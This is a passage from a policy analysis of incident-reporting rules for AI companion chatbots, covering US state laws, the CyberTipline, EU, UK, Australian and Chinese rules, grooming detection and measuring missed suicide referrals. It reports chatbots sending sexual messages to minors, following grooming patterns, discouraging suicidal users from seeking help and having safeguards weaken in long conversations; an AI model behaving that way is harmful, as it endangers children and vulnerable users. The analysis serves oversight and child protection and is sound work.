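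A separate duty in Article 55 could matter more. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act's code of practice sets a limit of 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to mental or physical health. If a teenager in France died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI might therefore have to report the death, but a company whose small companion app ran on a less powerful model would not have to under Article 55.

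Even then, the company would have to accept that its model may have contributed to the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same position in Europe could conclude it had nothing to report. The duty also applies only if serious harm occurs. If a chatbot ignored a suicidal 14-year-old and her sister then helped her, there would probably be no serious incident to report, even though the chatbot's failure was the same as if she had died.

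Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can send a company a legally binding notice that requires it to answer questions about how it protects users, either once or at regular intervals. She can do this even if no death has occurred. In October 2025, she sent notices to four companion-chatbot companies, including Character Technologies and Chai Research, asking how they protected children from harms such as sexual conversations and encouragement of suicide. Companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

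These notices have an advantage over California's fixed list because the regulator can change its questions as it learns more. It could ask one company about missed referrals and another how many children it had found on adult accounts. But the regulator has to know what to ask, and an answer about general practice may not reveal a particular failure. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 add rules on keeping sexual and self-harm material from children, including on companion chatbots. The codes mainly govern access and content, and don't create a system for reporting each harmful conversation.

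The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess risks to users, and Ofcom, the regulator, can require the largest services to publish transparency reports. The act was written for social media and search engines. It covers apps where users publish characters for others to talk to, and chatbots that search the web, but a chatbot with neither feature can fall outside most of the act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content.

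The act also has an unusual provision that lets Ofcom require a regulated service to provide information about a child's use of it when a coroner is investigating the child's death. Investigators could then get the complete conversations instead of relying on extracts chosen by a family's lawyers. But the process begins only after a death, and the authorities have to start it.

China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personalities and relationships. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. Large services must carry out security assessments and submit them to the provincial regulator, so officials receive more information about each product than they would in California. When a user explicitly threatens suicide, the provider is supposed to contact a guardian or emergency contact. As in California, the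 urgent message goes to the family. This is probably the right priority, but the authorities don't learn from it whether the same chatbot is failing other children.

### Which failures would an operator have to report?

Of the three kinds of failure, American reporting laws focus most on those involving suicidal users. The laws in California, Oregon, Washington and Georgia require operators to report how many referrals their chatbots made, but not the cases where a chatbot failed to make one. If a broken detector stopped issuing referrals, the operator's annual total would fall, and a reader could mistake the fall for an improvement in users' mental health.

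These laws don't require companies to report sexual content, either as individual events or as an annual total. Adam's Law prohibits operators from letting chatbots engage in obscene exchanges with children, and Georgia requires measures against sexual role-play with children, but a company that discovers a breach can correct it without telling the state. Federal law separately requires online services to report apparent child sexual exploitation, but this covers at most some of these exchanges.

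Companies generally don't have to report grooming patterns either. Georgia requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging a minor to keep secrets from parents or to rely on the chatbot alone for emotional support. But a company that found 500 such conversations would not have to disclose them unless an auditor in California treated them as a material deviation from Adam's Law.

If the four states' laws had been in force in 2023, Juliana Peralta's 55 suicidal messages would not have added to any of the states' totals, assuming *60 Minutes* is right that the app never got her any help. The operator's report could have been complete and accurate without them.

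## Reporting sexual content and grooming of minors

Federal law requires online services, including chatbot companies, to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit. But Congress had in mind people who trade abuse images or approach children online, and a sexual conversation between a chatbot and a 14-year-old usually falls outside the reporting duty.

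### What companies must already report

Section 2258A of title 18, reproduced in full in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a company to file a report once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to certain federal crimes. These include making, sharing or possessing sexual images of children, trafficking a minor for sex, and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. Congress added trafficking and enticement in May 2024, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*.

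The company must report "as soon as reasonably possible", with no fixed number of days. It must give its contact details and the facts that prompted the report, but may leave out the user's identity, the time, the location and the messages. NCMEC makes each report available to law enforcement. The company must preserve what it sent, along with related files that give context, for a year. Before 2024, the required period was 90 days.

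A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The statute does not require companies to monitor users or scan their messages. Requiring them to search private messages could create a constitutional problem, because a court might treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

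### What the AI figures show

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026). More than 400,000 were connected to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC could classify concerned images or other files. A little over 3,000, less than 1 per cent of the AI-related reports, fell into a leftover category that includes "chat-based exploitation".

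That small number is a poor measure of how often chatbots have sexual conversations with children. Companies generally don't have to report such conversations, and the category may consist largely of adults misusing chatbots. More than 200,000 other reports had too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. The totals also count reports rather than victims, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out.

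An earlier version of NCMEC's page gave a total of 1.5 million reports for 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of them, and none contained information that anyone could act on. This can happen partly because, under the law, a company risks a large fine for failing to report but none for leaving out optional details.

The number of reports also depends on what the law requires. According to Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025), reports of several kinds of exploitation rose sharply in the first half of 2025, and NCMEC attributed much of the increase to the wider reporting duty Congress had created the year before. A new reporting duty for chatbot companies would similarly produce a surge in its first year, even if the chatbots' behavior had improved.

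### When no person is committing the crime

If a company learns that a 40-year-old man has spent three weeks using its service to persuade a 14-year-old girl to meet him for sex, it must report him for apparent enticement. The company probably has nothing to report if the same messages come from a chatbot with the persona of a 40-year-old man.

The enticement law punishes a person who knowingly persuades a minor to engage in illegal sexual activity. A chatbot isn't a legal person, and its operator, which is one, would have to have done the persuading knowingly. It is also doubtful that typing out a story counts as sexual activity, since federal appeals courts have disagreed over whether the term requires physical contact. The laws on child sexual abuse material cover visual depictions, not text. Sending obscene material to a child under 16 is a separate federal crime that comes closer to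 what the chatbot did, but it isn't among the crimes that companies must report.

The duty does apply to images, so the operator would have to report a realistic sexual picture of a child that its chatbot generated, or a sexual picture that the girl sent of herself. In the second case, the form has optional fields for details about the individual who appears to have broken the law, but the girl is the only individual in the conversation. Police would presumably treat her as a victim, which would leave them with nobody to arrest.

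Congress has considered making the operator's conduct a crime. The version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) that came out of committee in May 2026 would fine a company up to $250,000 per offence for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. This would give prosecutors a suitable charge, but the offence would go in a new chapter of the criminal code and would not be on the list of offences that trigger a CyberTipline report, so prosecutors would have to find out about the conversations without one.

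The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), as amended by the state Senate in February 2026, would have required chatbot operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to report incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Virginia was not among the states with chatbot laws by late August. The bill's list of harms covered death, attempted suicide, self-harm needing medical attention, psychiatric emergencies and serious physical injury. A chatbot's sexual conversations with a child would not have been reportable unless the child also suffered one of these harms.

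### How serious a message has to be

A law that requires operators to report sexual content should define the term rather than leave the definition to them, because Meta's internal rules once classed romantic chats with children as acceptable. The GUARD Act offers useful wording. As introduced, it covered chatbots that might induce minors to "describe" sexual conduct, which could have included an honest conversation about contraception. The committee's version instead covers chatbots that "erotically" describe or simulate such conduct to minors.

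A single chatbot message that involves a minor in sexual content or grooming should be reportable, regardless of who began the exchange or whether it is part of a story. Sex education should not be reportable, nor should a conversation in which a boy asks whether he might be gay or a girl describes abuse by a relative. The girl needs help urgently, but letting her talk about the abuse is not a failure of the chatbot.

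Flirting and declarations of love are harder to classify. ParentsTogether Action put them in the same category as simulated sexual acts in its test of Character.AI. That is reasonable for a warning to parents, but reporting every instance would overwhelm a regulator. An operator could instead publish a yearly count of romantic messages to minors and report individual cases only when they are part of a grooming pattern.

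### What the operator must know about age

Most of the state companion laws protect minors when the operator knows or has reason to know a user's age, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. An earlier Virginia bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act*, defined "actual knowledge" to exclude what an operator merely should have known, so a company could have ignored strong hints that a user was 13.

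"Reason to know" is the better standard for reporting, but an age estimate alone shouldn't meet it. Suppose an app has 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adults, and its software identifies 80 per cent of the minors but mistakes 10 per cent of the adults for minors. The software would label 80,000 minors and 90,000 adults as under 18. Adults probably ask for sexual roleplay more often than minors do, so most reports based on the estimate would describe adults' private lives.

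An age estimate is enough to switch on a filter, because an adult wrongly classified as a minor can appeal. The operator should have further evidence before filing a report, such as a declared birth date, an age signal from the phone, a parent's complaint or a mention of eighth-grade homework. A reviewer can usually tell from the surrounding text whether "I'm 13" is a fact about the user or a line in a story.

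Critics of chatbot bills object that protecting children means checking everyone's age. When Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot bill 133 to 70 in September 2026, Representative Jason Ortitay, a Republican, said it would make companies "collect more information on everyone", including children, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). He added that a company would then have a record that a particular user was a child. The fight over the sale of Character Technologies' records showed that this concern is serious.

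The objection is strongest against bills like the GUARD Act, which would freeze every existing account on an AI companion until its owner proved they were an adult. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps would have to check. The chatbot company would learn that the user was a child without collecting an identity document. The flag is voluntary, so it would miss children whose parents never set it.

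A reporting duty can work without universal age checks, because operators can rely on an age flag where one exists and otherwise on what they already know about the user's age. This will miss some children who never reveal their age, but that is better than asking every adult for a passport so that operators can file reports about minors.

### Counting children instead of messages

If four characters send one girl 30 explicit messages in a week, an operator could count 30 incidents, four or one. Counting messages would flood the regulator with reports about one girl, as it would have with Juliana Peralta's 55 suicidal messages. Counting conversations would make the total depend on the app's design, since some apps start a new chat for every character and others keep a single thread. The best unit is the affected child, with later messages added to the same file.

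If a software update breaks a filter and 5,000 minors receive explicit replies, the operator should send one report about the fault, with the number of children affected and a few sample cases. Sending 5,000 separate reports would be no more useful. This rule would do much to prevent a repeat of Amazon's 1.1 million unusable reports. Requiring a person to confirm each case or fault before the company files a report would also help.

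The reporting deadline should run from the moment software flags the conversation or someone complains. If it ran from the moment the operator confirmed the problem, a company could avoid reporting by leaving flagged chats unread. Fifteen days, the period in the Virginia bill, is reasonable for sexual content that the operator has already stopped, because the regulator's main task is to find out whether other children are affected. If the operator can't stop it, three days would be better.

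NCMEC is the wrong recipient for most of these reports. Its job is to help police find offenders and victims, and reports about a faulty chatbot would divert staff from cases of children who are being abused now. A state attorney general can demand records and sue, but would need technical staff to understand a report about a model update. Companies may also write guarded reports to an office that might prosecute them. Aviation avoids this problem by letting pilots send voluntary safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them. Chatbot companies would be required to report, so an attorney general is probably adequate, provided the form makes evasion difficult.

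### What the form should ask

CyberTipline data suggest that companies often leave optional fields blank. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark an image or video as AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. The Virginia bill would have required dates, a brief description, the reason for connecting the incident to the chatbot, and the company's response, but a regulator investigating sexual content would need more information.

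| Required field | What the regulator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first harmful message, the first flag and the human review | How long the failure lasted and how quickly the company responded |
| Registered age, and any other evidence of age | Whether minors are using adult accounts |
| Type of failure, with a short neutral description | Whether to treat it as sexual content, a grooming pattern or both |
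| Model version, character and safety settings | Whether the fault lies in the model, one persona or a switched-off filter |
| Who created the character | Whether an outside adult may be involved |
| Number of other minors who used the same character or version | How many children may be affected |
| What the company changed | Whether the failure could happen again |

The form should not ask for the child's name or a full transcript. A random case number would let the regulator request the conversation later if it had good reason to. Most investigations would probably begin with the model version and the number of children affected, neither of which identifies anyone.

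The operator should preserve the flagged messages and enough of the surrounding chat to understand them. It should keep these files for a year, as under the CyberTipline law, or longer if the regulator asks. Few employees should have access. The law should also bar the company from using the files as training data or including them in any sale. Otherwise, the reporting duty would create a collection of children's most intimate conversations that could be sold if the company went bankrupt.

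Children may not expect anyone to keep these conversations. Jones quotes a Character.AI chatbot that, in a test by two consumer groups, posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". If a child deletes her account, the company should remove her chats from the service but store the preserved portion separately until the year ends.

### Finding a pattern in harmless messages

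A filter that checks one message at a time can't reliably catch grooming, because each message may look harmless on its own. "Nobody gets you like I do" could be a song lyric, and "let's keep this between us" could refer to a surprise party. A detector has to combine evidence from many messages, often sent over several weeks.

One simple method begins with how common grooming patterns are and updates the odds whenever a new sign appears:

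New odds = old odds × (how often the sign occurs in grooming patterns ÷ how often it occurs in other chats)

Suppose that one minor in 1,000 on an app is in a conversation with a grooming pattern, and that three signs in the chatbot's messages occur at these invented rates:

| Sign | In grooming patterns | In other chats | Chance of grooming, given this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else understands the user | 90% | 30% | 0.3% |
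| The user should keep the chats secret | 60% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The conversation turns sexual | 80% | 4% | 2.0% |

None of these signs on its own would justify having an employee read a teenager's chats. All three together raise the chance to 64 per cent. That figure assumes the signs are independent, which probably makes it too high, because a harmless story about forbidden love might well contain all three. A real detector would have to learn from examples which signs tend to appear together and in what order.

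Most research on grooming detection concerns human offenders. In the 2012 PAN competition, teams had to find 254 sexual predators among more than 200,000 people in a collection of online chats. *A Two-step Approach for Effective Detection of Misbehaving Users in Chats*, by Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, describes the winning system, which first picked out suspicious conversations and then identified which participant was the predator. It flagged 204 people, 200 of them correctly, and missed 54 predators, about one in five.

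Detectors are unlikely to match those figures on a companion app. The predators' chats came from a group whose adult volunteers posed as children, and the ordinary chats came from other sites, so software could score well partly by learning to tell the sources apart. Human offenders also ask for photographs, find out when parents are away and arrange to meet. A chatbot has less reason to do any of this, so a detector trained to look for it might miss a character that relies only on affection and secrecy. Companion apps also contain a lot of romantic fiction, which would cause many more false alarms.

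Even a small rise in the false alarm rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose an app has two million minors, 2,000 of whom are in conversations with grooming patterns. A detector as sensitive as the 2012 winner would find about 1,575 of them. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the other minors, it would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms, and only 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. Filing them all would be useless, but reading them first is feasible. At ten minutes each, that would take about 3,600 hours, or a year's work for two people.

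The competition also gave the software completed chats to analyze. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (2021), Vogt, Leser and Akbik studied the harder task of raising an alarm during a conversation. Their software scores a moving window of messages and raises an alarm once several recent windows look suspicious. Requiring more suspicious windows reduces false alarms but gives the offender more time.

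A chatbot operator can avoid this problem in a way that a messaging service can't, because it controls one side of the conversation. At a low score, software could quietly stop the character from asking for secrecy or making romantic advances, without anyone reading the chat. A human would review the chat only at a high score. A false alarm at the lower level would just make the character a little less interesting.

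This would also reduce the intrusion that worries privacy advocates. For sexual content and grooming patterns, the detector can mostly score the chatbot's own messages, which the company's computers wrote. The chatbot's replies still reveal a lot about the user, though. Teenagers who know that a stranger might read them may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some would lose a useful outlet. But the companies already store these conversations, and OpenAI's staff already review flagged ones, so the duty would mainly add rules about who may read them and why.

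The reporting duty would also have to require some detection, which the CyberTipline law does not. Otherwise, an operator could appear safer by looking less carefully for incidents. A regulator could check detection by running test accounts that pose as teenagers and seeing whether the operator reports what happens to them.

### Adults who use chatbots to reach children

Sometimes there is a human offender. NCMEC warns that adults can use generative AI to create fake social media accounts and contact children through them. An adult could also build a character on a companion app that befriends children and then sends them to his own account elsewhere. These chats might look much like those in which a chatbot follows the pattern without anyone directing it.

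If a person is behind the messages, the operator should immediately send the CyberTipline everything it has on that person, because police may be able to stop them before they meet a child. If the chatbot generated them, the operator needs to fix the product. To find out which is the case, reviewers should read the character's written instructions and check whether the character gives out usernames or asks children to move to another app. When they can't tell, they should report to both NCMEC and the attorney general.

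Companies have put more effort into catching users who misbehave than into disclosing what their own models do. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a free tool that detects abuse images, along with ChatGPT warnings that pause accounts, according to Newsroom America. Pausing an account may stop an adult offender, but pausing the account of a child who has received sexual messages from a chatbot would punish the child for what the chatbot did.

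### An invented case

Tess is 14 but registered on a companion app as a 19-year-old. On 3 March, she starts talking to Adrian, a music-teacher character that another user created. On 9 March, Adrian tells her that nobody else understands her. On 12 March, she mentions her eighth-grade orchestra and her recent fourteenth birthday, and the app's software begins treating her as a minor.

The software also rescores her earlier chats. With one sign present, it estimates a 0.3 per cent chance of a grooming pattern. On 16 March, Adrian suggests that she not tell her mother about their talks, and the score rises to 8 per cent. A well-designed app would now stop Adrian from writing such things, but this one doesn't. On 21 March, Adrian turns the conversation sexual in a message too mild for the explicit-content filter to block. The score reaches 64 per cent, the software flags the account, and the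 15-day period starts.

A reviewer reads the chats on 23 March. She confirms the pattern and considers Tess's age well established, since someone inventing a story would be unlikely to complain about the same orchestra rehearsal three times. She takes Adrian offline, moves Tess's account to the settings for minors and preserves the relevant messages. Adrian's instructions contain no outside username or request to move the conversation elsewhere, and the person who wrote them has made only two other characters, both harmless. She finds no reason to contact the CyberTipline.

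Next, she looks for other children. Adrian has talked to 1,140 users who the company has reason to think are minors. In a random sample of 200, she finds the same pattern nine times, which suggests about 50 cases in all, so the company has its staff check the remaining 940.

The company files its report on 2 April, three days before the deadline. In it, the company identifies Tess by a case number, describes the sequence in four sentences, states that her registered age was wrong, names the model version and estimates how many other children were affected. It must send an update with the final count by 1 June. If other characters on the same model have been asking children to keep secrets, the regulator will know that removing Adrian wasn't enough.

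### Whether to tell her mother

Tess's mother doesn't know about any of this. There is a strong case for telling her, because she can talk to her daughter, take away the phone or find a therapist, and the attorney general cannot. Parents in several of the lawsuits learned what a chatbot had been writing to their child only after the child died.

But a notice about a sexual conversation can reveal more than the company intends. If Adrian had been female, a hostile parent might learn from it that Tess is attracted to women. Software that schools use to monitor pupils has already caused this kind of harm. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 29 per cent of LGBTQ students said that such monitoring had outed them or another student they knew. One outing in a large school could account for many of those answers, so the figure doesn't measure how many students were outed.

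Leaving the transcript and the character's name out of a notice to parents would help protect the child's privacy, but a parent may still demand to see the phone. The company also can't tell from the chats whether a parent is safe, and some children confide in a chatbot because of what is happening at home.

The company should tell the child first, in plain words, that the chatbot broke its rules, that she did nothing wrong and that she can talk to a person about it. For a child under 13, it should normally notify a parent as well. For an older teenager, it should offer to help her tell an adult of her choice and contact a parent only if she agrees or appears to be in serious danger. An adult trying to meet her would be a serious danger, but a chatbot character that the company has already deleted, such as a fictional music teacher, usually would not.

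Some parents will be angry to learn later that a company knew and didn't tell them, and some will be right that telling them would have helped. Reporting to the attorney general is easier to justify than telling parents because the report doesn't have to name anyone, and the attorney general can act on it without Tess's mother finding out who her daughter was talking to.

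## Reporting failures to refer suicidal users

An operator can search its chatbot's messages for sexual content and signs of grooming, but when the chatbot fails to refer a suicidal user, the warning signs are in the user's messages. If the operator's software had detected those signs, it would normally have displayed a crisis referral, so an operator whose software missed them doesn't know it has a failure to report.

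A law that required companies to report every missed referral would produce very few reports, because companies can't report misses they don't detect. The company with the worst detector might file none. Adam's Law has a similar weakness. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, an operator's duty to act on a credible and imminent threat begins only when it "determines" that there is one, so the duty doesn't apply if its software scores a desperate message as harmless.

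### How detection and referral work

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a small AI model that scores conversations for signs of danger as they happen. "Everyone would be better off without me" might score 0.85 out of 1, and "I'm so tired of school" 0.04. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and any message that scores higher triggers a referral. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes such a classifier for its chatbot, Claude. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. A banner then offers the user a helpline, a chat with a trained person or services in their country.

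Operators also train the chatbot to suggest help in its replies. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Sometimes an employee later reads the flagged conversation and decides what else to do.

The classifier's main difficulty is that many suicidal people never mention suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a primer written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil-society groups. It describes two common indirect signs, feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people. Many unhappy teenagers express both feelings without being suicidal. A clinician would ask about earlier attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictors of suicide, but a chatbot usually knows about them only if the user brings them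 up.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch more of these indirect messages, but it would also show a helpline to more people writing a sad story or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to get useful recall. How many it accepts is a business decision as well as a clinical one, because each referral may interrupt a conversation. None of the state laws that require referrals sets a minimum recall.

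The referral can still fail after the classifier has worked. A software fault may stop the banner from loading, or a girl using voice mode may never look at the screen. The banner may also give a helpline number while the character tells her that strangers on a phone line won't understand her, and the operator's records will still show a successful referral.

Human reviewers who see only what a classifier flags can dismiss its false alarms but can't catch the conversations it misses. They may also respond badly to the conversations they do see. *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a Californian bill on crisis conversations, describes the case of an 18-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier after its systems flagged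 posts about gun violence, but it hadn't told the police, and it discovered after the shooting that she had opened another account. A ban removes the user from the one account the company knows to watch, and for a suicidal teenager, it may also remove the only place where the company could have offered help.

### Long conversations

Detection and referral work worst in long conversations, which companion chatbots are built for. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but respond less safely after many messages. One likely reason is that the model's replies depend on the whole conversation, so hundreds of affectionate or fictional messages come to outweigh its safety training.

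A classifier that scores one message at a time can also miss warning signs that depend on earlier messages. A boy might write on Monday that he can't see himself reaching 16, and on Thursday ask for help wording a letter to his friends. The second message looks ordinary when it is scored without the first.

OpenAI announced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation shows signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Adam's Law restricts what a chatbot may remember about a child from one conversation to the next, but it exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so an operator could still keep notes like these.

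In OpenAI's tests, the rate of safe responses on suicide and self-harm rose by 50 per cent in long conversations and by 39 per cent when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which would leave four responses in ten unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave one in ten unsafe.

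Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A score of 95 per cent can't rise by half, so the two announcements must describe different tests or measures. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. It makes sense for engineers to change a test as the company learns more, but outsiders then can't tell whether ChatGPT became safer between the two dates, or by how much.

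### Why the number of referrals misleads

California and three other states will require operators to publish how many referrals they issue. To see what that number would show, suppose two operators each handle 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 warrant a referral (0.15 per cent, the same as OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users). One operator uses Detector A and the other uses Detector B, which is worse in every respect.

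| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| Share of harmless conversations flagged | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Warranted referrals issued | 1,125 | 750 |
| Unnecessary referrals issued | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Total referrals reported | about 2,120 | about 2,750 |
| Warranted referrals missed | 375 | 750 |

The operator with Detector B would report nearly 30 per cent more referrals, although it missed twice as many people. A parent comparing the two referral figures would probably choose the app that missed more people.

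Harmless conversations are so common that a small change in the false alarm rate can greatly change the total number of referrals. If Detector A began flagging 0.2 per cent of them instead of 0.1 per cent, it would issue about 1,000 more referrals. Its recall would have to fall from 75 to about 8 per cent to offset that increase. An operator could therefore report a steady total while its detector was getting much worse at finding suicidal users.

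Requiring operators to report detections as well as referrals would not solve this. If each operator displayed a message for every conversation its software flagged, both would report referring 100 per cent of detected cases.

A regulator could also ask what share of the flags were correct, which clinicians could estimate with little work by reading a few hundred of them. The share would be 53 per cent for Detector A and 27 per cent for Detector B. But an operator could reach 100 per cent by flagging only the 300 most blatant conversations, and its recall would then be 20 per cent.

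### Looking for the missed cases

To find out how many people a detector missed, somebody has to read conversations it didn't flag. Reading a random sample is slow because missed cases are rare. Detector A leaves about 998,000 conversations unflagged, and 375 of them warranted a referral. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about four of these, and clinicians would need more than 800 hours to find them at five minutes per conversation.

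Four cases are also too few for a good estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 110 to 1,020 missed referrals in total, which would put Detector A's recall between 52 and 91 per cent. A sample of the same size from Detector B would contain seven or eight missed cases on average, so chance could easily hide the difference between the two detectors.

Targeted sampling uses the classifier's scores to choose which conversations to read. Many of the missed conversations will have scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored in that range and contain 300 of the 375 missed cases. A random sample of 5,000 of them would contain about 75 missed cases, so the clinicians would read half as much and find nearly 20 times as many cases.

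The remaining 75 cases would be spread over almost 980,000 conversations that the classifier labeled safe. A reviewer who read 5,000 of those conversations would probably find no cases, but that would not prove there were none. The missed cases may involve the users for whom the detector works worst, such as teenagers who joke about death, use new slang or switch between languages. An operator that sampled only near the threshold would never find them.

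A second detector can help find them, provided it works differently from the first. An operator could have a larger, slower model read the full history of each account overnight, when speed doesn't matter. Suppose this model finds 600 conversations that clinicians agree warranted a referral, and Detector A had caught 450 of them:

Estimated recall = cases that both detectors found ÷ all the cases that the second detector found = 450 ÷ 600 = 75%

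The estimate would be accurate if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. But both will find the most explicit messages and miss many of the same subtle ones, so true recall is probably lower than the estimate.

People outside the company, such as a school counsellor who sees a conversation on a pupil's phone, can also find cases that every detector missed. Adam's Law provides for reports from outsiders. These will be too few and too unusual to show how common the failures are, but an operator that receives one can search for similar conversations, and a regulator can ask whether it did.

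Tests with invented users avoid the problem of rarity because the testers can make every message a warning sign. If clinicians wrote 200 messages that all warranted a referral and were as hard to spot as real ones, Detector A would catch about 150 and Detector B about 100, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in a similar way. These tests are best for comparing companies, while targeted samples of real conversations are better for estimating how many users a company failed.

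Unlike testing, sampling intrudes on users' privacy, because somebody must read thousands of conversations that gave the operator no reason for concern. The operator could reduce the intrusion by removing names and having clinicians read the conversations on its own secure computers. It could also have software discard obvious homework and coding questions first, but it might then miss a girl who stops in the middle of her algebra questions to say that she can't go on.

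### What operators should have to report

A useful law would require operators to regularly publish their recall (the share of suicidal users they refer to help) and the number of unnecessary referrals. Without the second figure, an operator could report perfect recall by showing a helpline to everyone. Operators should report figures for minors separately, because minors' suicidal messages may be harder or easier to recognise than adults'.

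The measurement needs expert labels, and experts often disagree. According to OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were desirable. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. At least three clinicians should therefore read each conversation and decide by majority whether it warranted a referral. The operator should also publish how often they disagreed. If it could drop the disputed conversations, its measured recall would rise, because software usually misses the cases that clinicians disagree on.

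A regulator should also keep a fixed, partly secret set of labelled conversations and have operators retest their chatbots on it after every major update. OpenAI could still change its own tests as often as it liked.

SB 243 does not say what counts as "evidence-based" measurement. The best-known clinical tool is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives clinicians a common way to describe the severity of a person's risk. An operator could use its categories to report recall separately for users who wished they were dead, those thinking about killing themselves and those who had made a plan. Recall of 75 per cent would be much more alarming if most of the missed users had a plan.

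Using a respected scale wouldn't alone make the measurement evidence-based, because clinicians use the scale to question a person, while a classifier has only what the person typed. The relevant evidence would be a comparison of the classifier's labels with those of clinicians reading the same conversations. Anthropic's published protocol also uses the term "evidence-based methods" for assessing how specific and imminent a user's risk is after a report from the user or a third party, which is harder than deciding whether to display a helpline.

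Operators shouldn't judge a referral by whether the user later attempted suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Saltz and Leibowicz quote him to show how hard suicide is to predict. If referrals were judged by deaths in that period, a detector that correctly referred 100 such people would appear to have been wrong about at least 96 of them.

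Recall doesn't measure how long users waited for a referral. The delay should run from the first message that clinicians think warranted a referral to the first referral the user received. An average would be misleading, because if an operator referred 900 users immediately and never referred another 100, its average delay among users who got a referral would be zero. It would be more informative to publish the share of users who were referred in the next reply, within ten messages, within a day, or never.

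All these figures belong in a periodic report, but some failures are clear enough to justify an incident report. An operator can find these without reading unflagged conversations. For example, if its records show that the classifier flagged 5,000 conversations in a week but the app displayed only 4,200 banners, 800 people may have gone without help. The operator should report the fault within days.

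Software can also search a chatbot's messages for signs that it discouraged a suicidal user from seeking help. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from telling a professional or a suitable adult about a health or safety concern, but operators don't have to report breaches. When a reviewer confirms that a chatbot did this to a child who had written about suicide, the operator should have to tell the attorney general within three days, because the same model may be writing the same thing to other children.

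Operators will learn about some deaths months later, from a parent, a coroner, a journalist or a lawsuit. Under Adam's Law, the duty to preserve records after a death depends on the operator knowing that the death was "based on" conversations with the chatbot. A company that denies any link could conclude that the duty doesn't apply, as it could under the European rules. A reporting duty should depend on facts that the company can check without admitting fault. It should apply when the operator receives credible information that a child has died by suicide or seriously self-harmed, and the child's account contains messages about suicide or self-harm.

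The operator would then send a short notice within a few days and a fuller report within about a month. For the fuller report, it would review the account to find the first warning sign, the score the classifier gave it, and when, if ever, the child received a referral. This review would be the operator's best chance to learn how it missed a user at risk. If the classifier had scored a message at 0.65 when the threshold was 0.7, for instance, the operator could look for other users whose messages scored just below the threshold and contact them in time to help.

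### California's proposal to pause the conversation

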